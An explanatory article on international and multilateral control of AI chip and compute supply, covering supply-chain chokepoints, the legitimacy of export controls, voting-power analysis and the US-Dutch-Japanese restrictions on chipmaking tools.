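# Multilateral and international control of the supply of AI computing power

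## The chokepoints in AI computing and the objection to who controls them

Multilateral control of AI computing power, known in AI policy as "compute", means that several states decide, jointly or through an international body, who may obtain the chips, chipmaking machines and cloud services that advanced AI depends on. Training a leading AI model often takes thousands of specialised chips in one large data centre, so a developer who can neither buy the chips nor rent time on them cannot build such a model. Today national governments control the supply separately, mainly through export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. The United States has the most influence because many of the leading firms are American and its export law also covers some goods that foreign firms make with American technology.

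Proposals for joint control range from a shared licensing policy among the few supplier states to an international agency with its own inspectors. Some supporters want to close loopholes in existing controls, while others want to limit what the United States can do alone, or to give a say to countries that buy chips but do not make them.

### From design file to data centre

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once, which is most of the work in training and running a neural network. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) follows such a chip from specification to data centre and cites an OECD estimate that semiconductor production can take more than a thousand process steps and, for some circuits, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Buyers can choose among suppliers for many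 of these inputs, but at a few stages only one, two or three firms can do the job. Such a stage is a chokepoint, because whoever controls those firms can cut everyone else off.

Engineers design chips with specialised software, most of which comes from Synopsys and Cadence in the United States and from Siemens EDA, a German-owned business headquartered in Oregon. The leading chip designers are also American. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with explanatory notes. AMD is its main competitor. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes how Broadcom works with large data-centre operators such as Google on the operators' own chips. Designing chips takes far less equipment than manufacturing them, but newcomers find it hard to enter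 the field because the software, the libraries of circuit blocks, the engineers' skills and the factory's specifications all have to work together. A customer who replaces one of them must test the rest again.

A factory then prints the design onto a silicon wafer layer by layer, using light to mark the circuit patterns, a process called lithography. Machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light print the finest patterns, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that makes them. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print coarser patterns. ASML leads that market too, though Nikon and Canon of Japan also sell DUV machines. Other machines lay down thin films, etch them away and look for defects. The largest makers of these are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Japanese chemical companies supply most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive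 coating on the wafer. A factory cannot produce chips if it lacks any essential class of machine, so the Dutch, Japanese and American governments, which have partly aligned their controls on chipmaking tools since 2023, can each delay a new plant at the frontier. Short supply adds to their leverage. Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, described customers eager to secure orders for 2030, with demand likely to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028.

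Most designers of AI chips own no factory and send their designs to contract manufacturers, called foundries, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC had a record 72.5% of the world's foundry business in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea came second with 5.9% and SMIC of China third with 5.4%, according to 蘇 (2026) in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, which uses the same data. These percentages cover every kind of chip that foundries make, including those for phones and laptops. For the most advanced processors inside AI chips, TSMC's share was around 90% in 2025, according to the draft treaty's notes. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) cites an OECD warning that aggregate market shares can understate dependence on a particular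 input with no ready substitute, and TSMC is a fair example. The company has become more open about the bargaining power this dependence gives it, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*.

Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor and deliver data fast enough to keep it busy. Three firms divide the market. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18% (rounded figures), according to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) treats this as a race between rivals, which it is for memory buyers. The race makes almost no difference to legal control, because both firms are South Korean and their government had authority over roughly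 four-fifths of the market in either year.

Packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit, and TSMC is central to this step too. Server makers build the units into racks, which go into data centres. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run the largest clouds and rent out computing time across the world. A customer abroad can therefore use thousands of AI chips without importing any, but may lose access to them all if the cloud company closes the account.

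*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses public data to map the supply chain as a network of sellers and buyers, then ranks the participants by how far upstream they are. TSMC, Broadcom and several specialist cloud companies rank near the top, while the United States government ranks near the bottom, as a customer. The exact order means little, because the search started from AI model companies and missed many links. Even so, the government's low rank shows that a map of sales leaves out the power to forbid them.

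No single state could currently run the whole chain. American chip designers and cloud companies depend on Asian factories and memory, the factories depend on foreign machines, and ASML depends on specialised parts from several countries. Supplying a buyer takes cooperation at every stage, so a refusal at any one stage is enough to deny the buyer if nobody else can fill the gap. The power to deny a buyer compute, or the means to make it, is therefore more widely spread than the power to supply them. The Netherlands and Taiwan both have the power to deny. The American government has it at several stages and can also restrict production in other countries. Under the foreign direct product rule, American licence requirements extend to certain goods that factories abroad make with American software or equipment. In 2020 the American government used the rule to stop TSMC from making advanced chips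 for the Chinese company Huawei.

### Why people who want to govern AI look to hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that set compute apart from the other inputs to AI. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they fill big buildings and draw a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable because a seller can withhold a physical object, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to keep from people. A chip's computing power is easy to measure and report. A few firms dominate several steps of chip production.

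The last property makes inspection look practical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that AI chip production needs fewer than 20 fabrication plants. Inspectors at those plants could in principle count the chips as they left. That would be more reliable than searching for data centres afterwards, because a government in an adversarial setting might hide a data centre or spread one training run over several sites. The draft treaty would also monitor memory factories, packaging, testing, server assembly and the EUV machines. Its notes raise the concern that a country could join an agreement, build up its own chip industry while a member, and then leave with factories that would keep producing chips for years.

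How long the supply chain will stay this narrow is uncertain. China's domestic industry already makes some notable AI chips, according to the draft treaty's notes. SMIC's revenue rose by 20% in the second quarter of 2026, but this is weak evidence of a breakthrough in AI processors because 蘇 attributes the growth largely to consumer electronics, memory and the lesser chips used alongside AI processors. Even a complete count of chips would show how much computing somebody could do, but little about what they do with it.

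*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists visibility and allocation among the capacities that control of compute would give a government. Visibility is the ability to track who is developing AI, and allocation is the ability to influence "which AI systems are built, when, and by whom". Readers who trust the government in question will find these capacities reassuring, but everyone else has reason to see them as the problem.

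### How a place in the chain becomes a means of coercion

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how ordinary commerce gives a few states this kind of power. Businesses seeking efficiency build networks in which most exchange passes through a few hubs. Newcomers connect to the hubs because others already have, and the firms that run the hubs learn more and lower their costs as they grow, so their lead tends to last. Nobody need intend a political result, but every hub lies within some state's jurisdiction, and that state can give orders to the firm that runs it. The state can demand the information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could watch everybody. It can also bar others from the hub and penalise those who use it, which they call the chokepoint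 effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, summarises the idea as an actor exploiting its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others in it.

Their main case is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks send each other payment instructions. European and American banks set it up in 1973 as a cooperative based near Brussels, to replace telex, which was slow and insecure. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank without it could hardly do business abroad. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could use it both to watch payments and to shut countries out. The American government could also collect vast amounts of information from internet firms on its soil, but it had no legal means to make them cut other countries off, so on the internet it had only the panopticon effect. The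 European Union had SWIFT on its own territory but no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, and it could direct the service only when its member states agreed unanimously on sanctions.

So a state needs both jurisdiction over a hub and domestic institutions able to use it. Where hubs lie in several jurisdictions, the states concerned may have to act together, and chips fit this description closely. The United States has the institutions, through a Department of Commerce licensing system with wide legal reach, but ASML and TSMC are based abroad. This is the structural reason why allied governments matter to American policy and why any of them might hope to bargain over it.

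The comparison between chips and bank messages is imperfect. Farrell and Newman's detailed evidence comes from finance and the internet, and they mention supply chains only briefly. Chipmaking is concentrated more because of enormous fixed costs and accumulated know-how than because customers join the network their peers use. A bank cut off from SWIFT is affected the same day, but chips already delivered keep working, so a sales ban takes effect slowly, as buyers go without the next generation of chips and spare parts. The cloud is the stage most like SWIFT, because the provider can withdraw the service at will.

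Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had argued that networks make states depend on each other, which weakens attempts at coercion. Farrell and Newman set out to rebut this older view. The chip industry partly supports both sides. Supplier states do depend on each other, and the United States would hurt itself by cutting off Taiwan. A country that buys chips but contributes nothing to making them has no comparable way to retaliate. China does, because it dominates the supply of several minerals that the industry needs, but it is an exception.

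Using a chokepoint to coerce others also weakens it. Farrell and Newman observe that when the United States first excluded the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from global supply chains, Beijing appears to have begun a major rethink of its reliance on foreign chipmakers. They expect more damage if American allies come to think that Washington is abusing its position, because the allies control key hubs themselves or could build alternatives.

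### The objection, and what would answer it

People outside the supplier states cannot vote for the governments that decide whether they may have compute. If AI becomes as important to medicine, industry and defence as its makers expect, officials in Washington, and to a lesser degree in The Hague, Tokyo, Seoul and Taipei, will shape the prospects of billions of people abroad. The complaint is familiar from finance. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 and applied them to European companies, France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, protested that America was not the "economic policeman of the planet".

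A defender of export controls can answer that every state decides what its own firms may sell, and that nobody has a right to buy a chip. This is a good answer when the American government stops an American company from selling an American product. It is much weaker when an American rule requires a Taiwanese factory to refuse certain customers, because one state is then making law for people in another. Even a plain refusal to sell seems harder to defend when the buyer has no other supplier.

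Going further requires an account of legitimacy, which is the right to make binding decisions, not just the ability to enforce them. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) say that an institution has this right when its officials are morally justified in making rules and penalizing disobedience, and the people under the rules have a moral reason to comply, or at least not to obstruct, that does not depend on whether they approve of each rule. They distinguish this from legitimacy in the sociological sense, which is a widespread belief that an institution has the right to rule.

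Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, identifies two sources of legitimacy in democracies. Input legitimacy comes from the say that the governed have in decisions, and output legitimacy comes from decisions that effectively solve their common problems. He adds that policies that cut into life, liberty or property require stronger arguments than policies that leave nobody's important interests worse off. Within national democracies, he thinks, strength in one kind of legitimacy cannot fully make up for weakness in the other. American chip controls have input legitimacy at home, through Congress and elections. Abroad they have almost none and must rely on output legitimacy, through the claim that they benefit everybody by keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. A government that sees the danger differently, or suspects that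 the real purpose is commercial, has little reason to accept that claim.

Buchanan and Keohane think the consent of states could not fill the gap by itself. Tyrannies have no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring every state's agreement would give them a veto. The consent of democracies counts for more, but a weak democracy often has little choice but to join an institution, so its consent is hardly voluntary. Democratic governments also answer to their own citizens and tend to neglect the legitimate interests of foreigners, which is the objection to American control of compute. Worldwide democracy would meet that objection, but there is no global public or political structure to support it.

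Their own standard is more modest. They presume an institution illegitimate unless rights-respecting democracies continue to consent to it, and then judge it on three qualities. First, it must not persist in serious injustice, by which they mean mainly violations of basic human rights. Second, it must bring benefits that people could not get otherwise, and no feasible alternative should do markedly better. Third, its conduct must match its declared procedures and goals. On this third quality, they cite a finding that the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s was more lenient with borrowers that had rich and powerful patrons. A compute authority would fail in the same way if it licensed its leading members' friends and refused everyone else on grounds of safety. The more fully an institution has these qualities, the stronger its claim to legitimacy, though in extraordinary circumstances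 one that lacks a quality may still be legitimate.

Outsiders can rarely check such things for themselves, so Buchanan and Keohane also require an institution to publish usable information, justify its more controversial decisions in public and let critics dispute the terms of its accountability, including whom it answers to. They note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. They wrote with bodies such as the World Trade Organization in mind, and a joint compute authority would be an institution of that kind, unlike a national licensing office. The obvious alternative for judging its benefits would be the present American controls.

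### Three aims that pull apart

One aim of joint control is to restrain the strongest state. On this view, the problem is that Washington can act alone, so a rule should require it to get a partner's agreement before it cuts off a buyer. The partner need not care about the buyer. Another rich supplier with different interests is enough, because it can block a decision that serves only American interests. However, Scharpf observes of democratic constitutions that each added safeguard against abuse tends to add a veto, and that more vetoes make effective action harder. Likewise, an arrangement that stops Washington from abusing its position may also stop it from responding to a real emergency.

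Giving affected states a voice is a more ambitious goal, and a club of suppliers does not achieve it, however carefully its members check one another. Countries that depend on imported compute would need a way to learn why they were refused, contest the reasons and influence the rules. This is the goal that addresses input legitimacy, and supplier governments have the least to gain from it.

Many officials who favour cooperation have a third purpose, to make the controls work better. One country's refusal to sell achieves little if a firm in another country takes the order, so suppliers coordinate to leave the buyer no alternative. This coordination may add to output legitimacy if the controls avert a danger that the buyer's own population shares. If the controls mainly preserve the suppliers' military or commercial lead, they solve a problem that the buyer does not share, and better coordination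 strengthens the original objection.

If the United States and the Netherlands agreed that neither would refuse a licence for a chipmaking machine without the other's consent, the agreement would restrain Washington. If they agreed instead that a refusal by either would bind both, the controls would be tighter and each government would have more power to deny licences than it has now. Neither agreement would give a company in Brazil a say.

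## How voting rules divide the power to cut off supply

Any government that controls an indispensable stage in the supply of AI chips can keep a buyer from getting them, so each additional government with such control adds a veto. Suppose three governments each control one stage. If a firm in a fourth country develops an indispensable component that nobody else can make, its government gains a veto too, and the other three keep theirs. Buyers then need four permissions instead of three. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments therefore cannot use the strength of ASML or TSMC to make the United States approve a sale, except by threatening to withhold something in return.

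A rival supplier of the same item has the opposite effect. If firms in two countries can make the same machine, a buyer goes without only if both governments refuse. Nikon and Canon compete with ASML in DUV machines, so a buyer refused by the Dutch government may still be able to buy from Japan. This competition protects buyers without a treaty, unless the suppliers agree to refuse together. Where no substitute exists, the strongest state can cut off supply alone unless it has accepted a rule requiring the others' agreement.

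### Minimum controls and limits on national controls

Most agreements on export controls contain no such rule. They set minimum controls, so each member promises to require licences for the goods on a common list but may control more. This is true even in the European Union, whose members accept more common law than any other group of states. Its regulation on dual-use goods (those with both civil and military uses) has a common list, but Article 9 lets a member restrict unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026), 19 of the 27 members, including the Netherlands, have added controls under that article. Germany's additions cover exports of some machines for etching chips and some electron microscopes for imaging them, except to other EU members and a listed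 group of other countries.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main export control regime for dual-use goods, adopts its common control list by consensus, so any member can keep an item off it. But the list only sets a minimum, and the member that proposed the item can still control it under its own national rules. An objection therefore protects the objector's own exporters but does not stop the proposing member from restricting sales to a buyer.

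An agreement that limits national controls works the other way, by forbidding a member to refuse a licence unless the others, or enough of them, agree. World trade law already has a weak version, since it generally bans restrictions on exports but allows members to do what they consider necessary for their essential security. A government that wants to withhold chips will nearly always cite security, so the exception covers most of the relevant cases. Without the exception, a government might have to let its firms supply a buyer that its intelligence services think dangerous. Few governments would promise this, and the United States has less reason to than most.

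### Three states and one buyer

Suppose three states each control an indispensable stage, and each independently wants to refuse a buyer with probability 0.8. If any one state can deny supply, the buyer is supplied only when all three are willing, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so the probability of denial is 0.992. If denial requires a majority, its probability is 0.896, the sum of 0.512 (all three favour it) and 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384 (exactly two do). If denial requires all three to agree, its probability is 0.512.

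Whether a 0.512 probability of denial is good or bad depends on the buyer. If the buyer is dangerous and each state recognises this with probability 0.8, a rule that requires unanimity to deny supply still leaves the buyer supplied almost half the time. If the buyer is harmless but each state would mistakenly want to refuse it with probability 0.2, it is denied almost half the time when any one state may deny, and almost never under unanimity. The table gives these probabilities of denial, as well as those that result when the states' views are correlated.

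| Who must favour denial | Dangerous buyer, independent views | Dangerous buyer, correlated views | Harmless buyer, independent views | Harmless buyer, correlated views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one state | 0.992 | 0.896 | 0.488 | 0.344 |
| Two of three | 0.896 | 0.848 | 0.104 | 0.152 |
| All three | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.008 | 0.104 |

No voting rule does best on both dangerous and harmless buyers, so the choice depends on how common dangerous buyers are and how much worse it is to supply one than to refuse a harmless one. Suppose one application in ten comes from a dangerous buyer and states judge applications independently. Letting any one state deny does the least harm if supplying a dangerous buyer is more than 36 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Requiring unanimity to deny does the least harm if it is less than 2.25 times as bad, and majority voting is best in between. Much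 of the disagreement over how to design joint controls is about this ratio. People who expect AI to cause catastrophes will put it far above 36, while those who see mainly commercial rivalry will put it near one.

Adding members makes both extreme rules worse. With ten states instead of three, a rule that all must agree to deny supply would stop the dangerous buyer with a probability of only 0.107, and a rule that any one state can deny it would shut out the harmless buyer with a probability of 0.893.

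The correlated columns assume that the three states share a single view half the time, perhaps because they rely on the same intelligence report, and judge independently the rest of the time. This gives a correlation of 0.5 between any two of them. The three rules then give more similar results, and if the states always shared a view, every rule would give the same result as one state deciding alone. The change matters most for the harmless buyer under unanimity, whose risk of refusal rises from 0.008 to 0.104 because a single shared mistake can now lead all three states to refuse.

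*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), which reviews work on correlated voters going back to Ladha (1992), concludes that majority rule loses its accuracy advantage as voters become more alike. Ladha also showed that a majority can become more accurate when groups of voters tend to differ, even if some of the voters are badly informed. For AI models that are each right 80% of the time, *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates that between 21% and 90% of a single model's error would remain in a majority vote, however many models took part. Governments may be more or less correlated than AI models, but adding more of them also has limited benefit if they judge alike, so one partner that judges differently is more useful to a buyer than several that do not.

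### Measuring a member's share of the power

The rules described so far give each state one vote. Large contributors to a joint body usually want more, as in Intelsat, the satellite consortium, where votes followed investment. However, a member's influence can differ greatly from its share of the votes. In a committee whose members hold 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes, any two members form a majority, so the member with 2% has as much power as each of the others (Kurz, 2016, *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*). From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg's vote in the Council of what is now the European Union could never affect the outcome (Petróczy, 2025, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*).

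The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices measure a member's voting power by how often it is critical, meaning that its departure would turn a winning coalition into a losing one. The Banzhaf index is the number of winning coalitions in which a member is critical, divided by the sum of these counts for all members. For the Shapley-Shubik index, members join a coalition one at a time, in every possible order, and each member's score is the share of orders in which its arrival makes the coalition win.

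Suppose A has two votes, B and C have one each, and a proposal needs three votes to pass. The winning coalitions are AB, AC and ABC. A is critical in all three, B only in AB, and C only in AC. That makes five critical positions, so A's Banzhaf index is 3/5 and the others have 1/5 each. The Shapley-Shubik index uses the six orders in which the members can join a coalition. A completes the quota in the four orders where it comes second or third. When A comes first, the second member completes it. A therefore has 4/6, or 2/3, of the power, and B and C have 1/6 each. A has half the votes but more than half the power by either measure, because nothing can pass without it.

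A buyer's access depends heavily on whether members vote to deny a licence or to grant one. If it takes three votes to deny, A can block any denial but needs B or C to impose one. If it takes three votes to grant, A can deny a licence alone by voting no. A has more power to cut off supply under the second rule, yet its indices are 3/5 and 2/3 under both. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) explains why this happens with the Banzhaf measure: for every case in which a member's yes vote is decisive, there is a matching case, identical except for that member's vote, in which its no vote is decisive.

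The indices also don't measure how easy it is to reach a decision. Three states with one vote each have a third of the power apiece under every rule in the table, but the probability of denying the dangerous buyer ranges from 0.512 to 0.992. An index can help members divide votes once they have settled what they are voting on and how many votes a decision takes, but those earlier choices matter more to buyers.

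### The American veto in the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency, is the best-studied case of weighted voting among states. Each of its 191 members has a fixed number of basic votes, plus more in proportion to its financial stake. Ordinary decisions require a majority of the votes cast, but some of the most important require 85% of all votes. The United States has about 16.5%, so it is the only country that can block those decisions by itself, though it cannot pass even an ordinary decision alone.

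The veto lets the US Congress hold up a change in the Fund without voting against it. Members agreed in 2010 to shift votes towards emerging economies, but the change took effect only in January 2016, after Congress had approved it. They agreed on another increase in financial stakes in December 2023. Petróczy puts its start at the end of 2024, but a US Treasury statement summarised in *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) shows that the administration was still seeking Congress's approval in October 2026.

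The indices disagree about how much power this veto gives the United States. According to work by Dennis Leech that Petróczy summarises, American power is much greater than the country's share of the votes at a threshold of 50%, but its measured power falls steeply as the threshold rises. Kurz found that at 85% the Banzhaf index puts the United States almost level with Japan, which has only about 6% of the votes and no veto. The Shapley-Shubik index still shows a clear gap.

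The Banzhaf index gives a veto little extra weight because it treats every member as if it voted by coin toss, and almost every proposal would then fail anyway. Kurz's count of winning coalitions implies that if all 188 members in 2016 had voted this way, a proposal would have reached 85% about once in 87,000 votes. Nearly all the winning coalitions would only just have reached 85%, so most would have failed without Japan, as all would have failed without the country that holds the veto. Real proposals come to a vote after long negotiation and with wide support, so the one country that can block them has far more influence than Japan.

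The choice of index matters a great deal in a body with one large member and many small ones, which a joint compute body might well resemble. Petróczy considers a member with 20% of the votes and a hundred others that share the rest equally. Under simple majority, the large member has 74% of the power by the Banzhaf index and 25% by the Shapley-Shubik index. The Banzhaf index treats each member's vote as a coin toss, so the small members' votes nearly cancel out and the large member usually decides the result. Petróczy prefers the Banzhaf index here, citing Leech's evidence that the Shapley-Shubik index understates the largest member's influence in real bodies of this shape. By the Banzhaf index, a threshold of 58% or 59% would bring power in the IMF closest to vote shares. Abizadeh and Vetta propose five conditions that a measure should meet in its treatment of members with a veto, and find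 that the Banzhaf index fails four of them and the Shapley-Shubik index two.

A compute body that copied the 85% threshold would have to decide whether to apply it to denying a buyer or to granting a licence. If denials required 85% of the votes, the United States could use its veto to stop other members from cutting off a buyer, but it would need nearly everybody's support to cut one off itself. If licences required 85%, the United States could still block supply on its own, as it can now, and its refusals would also carry the authority of an international organisation.

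### Power that does not come from votes

Abizadeh and Vetta distinguish between power that comes from the voting rules alone and power that also reflects what the members want and how they can pressure each other. The two classic indices measure the first kind. A government deciding whether to accept a joint rule has to consider both.

The most important factor that voting rules leave out is a member's outside option, meaning what it can do if no agreement is reached. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten, 2017) models bargaining among states with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. In the model, a superpower that can act alone or with an ally obtains agreements that the others would otherwise have vetoed, though usually not its preferred ones.

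Suppose the strictness of controls is measured on a scale from 0 to 10. The United States wants 9, the Netherlands wants 4, the present level is 4, and any change needs the consent of both. If the United States has no alternative to an agreement, the level stays at 4. Now suppose it can use its own law to force Dutch firms to level 8, but with diplomatic and commercial damage equal to two points on the scale. Acting alone would leave it one point short of its goal, for a total loss of three points, so it will accept any agreement at 6 or above. The Netherlands prefers any agreement below 8 to being forced to 8. The two will therefore settle somewhere between 6 and 8, even though they have equal formal power and the Netherlands keeps its veto.

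The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, is close to this example. It would make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan tighten their controls on selling chipmaking equipment to China or face American restrictions on their firms, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on reports by Reuters and Bloomberg. The allies would have 150 days to comply, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on chip and AI supply chains, in June 2026 while lobbying against the bill (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). In early December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in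 ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily Online, another Chinese state outlet.

The Dutch government has also talked of considering countermeasures with the EU if the bill becomes law. A credible threat of retaliation can restrain the strongest state where a vote does not. In the example, countermeasures would increase Washington's penalty for acting alone. If that penalty were five points instead of two, Washington would lose six points in total by acting alone, more than the five it loses under the status quo, so the Dutch could hold out for level 4.

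A state that depends on an ally for defence may vote as that ally wishes, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all rely on American military support. If B always follows A in the committee with votes of 2, 1 and 1, A controls three of the four votes and needs no other support. Among three equal states, one follower is enough to give A a majority. Under unanimity with one follower, the remaining independent member can still block a denial, and the probability of denying the dangerous buyer is 0.64. With two followers, it returns to 0.8, the same as if A decided alone.

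Petróczy describes a study by Fuad Aleskerov and colleagues that built such ties into the indices, using economic integration and geographic proximity to judge which IMF members were likely partners. At high voting thresholds, the group of countries led by the Netherlands had more power than the United States. Another study in Petróczy's review found that a united European bloc could match or exceed American influence in the Fund. These findings depend heavily on which countries are assumed to side with each other, but the second gives the Dutch government a practical reason to bargain through the EU.

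Control of the agenda is harder to measure. The standard indices measure who can pass or block a given proposal. When the IMF's Executive Board chooses a managing director from a shortlist of three, how the shortlist is drafted and how the votes are counted also matter. *Influence in Weighted Committees* (2019) extends the indices to such choices. In related work that Petróczy summarises, the United States does best when the candidate with the most votes wins without a runoff, and other members do better with one. In the bargaining example, the side that drafts a take-it-or-leave-it text can get the end of the range it prefers, level 8 for Washington or level 6 for The Hague.

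When exports need the members' approval, the chair's most valuable power over the agenda may be to leave a licence application off it. The goods can't be exported without approval, so this denies the application without a vote. A deadline after which the sale goes ahead would remove this power, but it would also let a dangerous buyer get the goods whenever the members were slow to decide.

An agreement could ease the conflict by treating urgent denials differently from lasting ones. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives the United States and China a veto each, but lets the director-general tighten certain technical limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses unless the executive council approves it. Members of a compute agreement could similarly let any one state suspend a sale for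 ninety days and require unanimity to refuse it for longer. If the states judge independently, the harmless buyer would face a delay with probability 0.488 and a lasting refusal with probability 0.008. The dangerous buyer would still get its chips almost half the time, ninety days late, unless the state that stopped the sale used the delay to persuade the others. The rule would also have to bar that state from suspending the same sale again when the ninety days ended.

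## The Dutch, Japanese and American controls on chipmaking tools

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have coordinated their controls on chipmaking tools since January 2023. They have published no agreement and have no joint office or voting rule. Each government keeps its own list of controlled machines and issues its own licences. This arrangement is the closest thing to joint control of compute now in force. People still dispute whether the Dutch and Japanese governments joined freely or because the United States could have imposed much the same controls on their firms.

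### The EUV machine that never reached China

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, widely reported to be SMIC. American officials first looked for a way to block the sale under their own law. At the time, the United States could require a licence for many high-tech goods shipped to China from other countries, but only if American components made up more than 25% of their value. The Department of Commerce audited the machine and found that its American content was below the threshold, according to a source in Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*.

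The Americans had no legal means to stop the sale, so they tried to persuade Dutch officials in at least four rounds of talks. In June 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale. Rutte received an intelligence report at the White House on 18 July about what might follow if China acquired the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June. A public Dutch database showed no new licence in the following eight weeks, the normal period for considering a renewal, and the $150 million machine did not ship.

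Much of this account rests on anonymous sources, but the American ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, publicly confirmed the pressure. He told a Dutch newspaper that such technology "does not belong in certain places", according to Dutch News' *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). A Dutch foreign ministry spokeswoman told Reuters that the government had "sovereign discretion" over licences. She was right in the narrow legal sense, because the Dutch stopped sales of their most advanced machine to China when American law could not force them to. However, Washington was already considering a threshold below 25%.

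### American rules and an unpublished understanding

The American rules of 7 October 2022 covered 11 types of tool used only to make advanced chips. The Department of Commerce would by default refuse to allow their sale to Chinese-owned factories. "Advanced" meant logic chips of the 16-nanometre generation or better, and memory chips above comparable thresholds. The rules also restricted general-purpose tools, but only at factories that made such chips. SMIC could therefore still buy general-purpose American tools for its 28-nanometre plants but not for its 14-nanometre ones, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

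Nobody outside the United States made good substitutes for those 11 types, but the rules gave Dutch and Japanese firms a reason to develop them, because with American competitors barred they would have had a large Chinese market to themselves. CSIS estimated, without giving a calculation for either figure, that China would need decades to replace the American tools alone but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. If the difference between those estimates is even roughly right, the allies could have defeated the American policy by letting their firms compete. The United States also wanted limits on lithography, where Dutch and Japanese companies had more than 99% of the world market for the main machines in 2019.

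The October 2022 rules gave the United States little legal control over sales of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking tools. Swanson (2023), in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology*, reported that the rules covered chips made abroad with American technology but not the machines that make chips. American officials therefore had to negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan, and the three governments reached an agreement on 27 January 2023.

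The three governments announced nothing. Rutte had said that day that his government would communicate "in a very limited way" on such a sensitive topic, according to South China Morning Post's *Joe Biden wins deal with Netherlands and Japan on China chip curbs*. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", since the governments still had details to settle. People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the allies would stop their firms from replacing the American tools that China could no longer buy, and would restrict advanced lithography machines. CSIS inferred most of the other terms from the design of the American rules and from Dutch law.

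CSIS attributes the secrecy to the allies' fear of Chinese retaliation and presents it as a sign that Washington took their concerns seriously. The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell whether a later control carried out a promise made in January 2023 or met a new American demand. An understanding without a text also fails Buchanan and Keohane's test of public information and justification.

### From an American request to a national licence

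The United States has usually taken the initiative. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2023), a Japanese law firm, says that the United States asked Japan and the Netherlands for restrictions similar to its own and that both then tightened their rules. Both allies acted under national law because the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list covered no scanners less advanced than EUV and Russia had made clear that it would veto changes.

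Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) took public comments from 31 March to 29 April 2023 and issued its rules on 23 May, and they took effect on 23 July. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* points out that the rules apply to all destinations, contrary to press reports that they targeted China. Exporters need a METI licence for 23 types of equipment, with a simpler procedure for exports to 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*. The rules also cover programs designed for use with the listed equipment, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japanese Government Imposes Additional Controls on Semiconductor Related Items* (2023). The rules do not name China, but it is not among the destinations with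 the simpler procedure, and METI decides each application.

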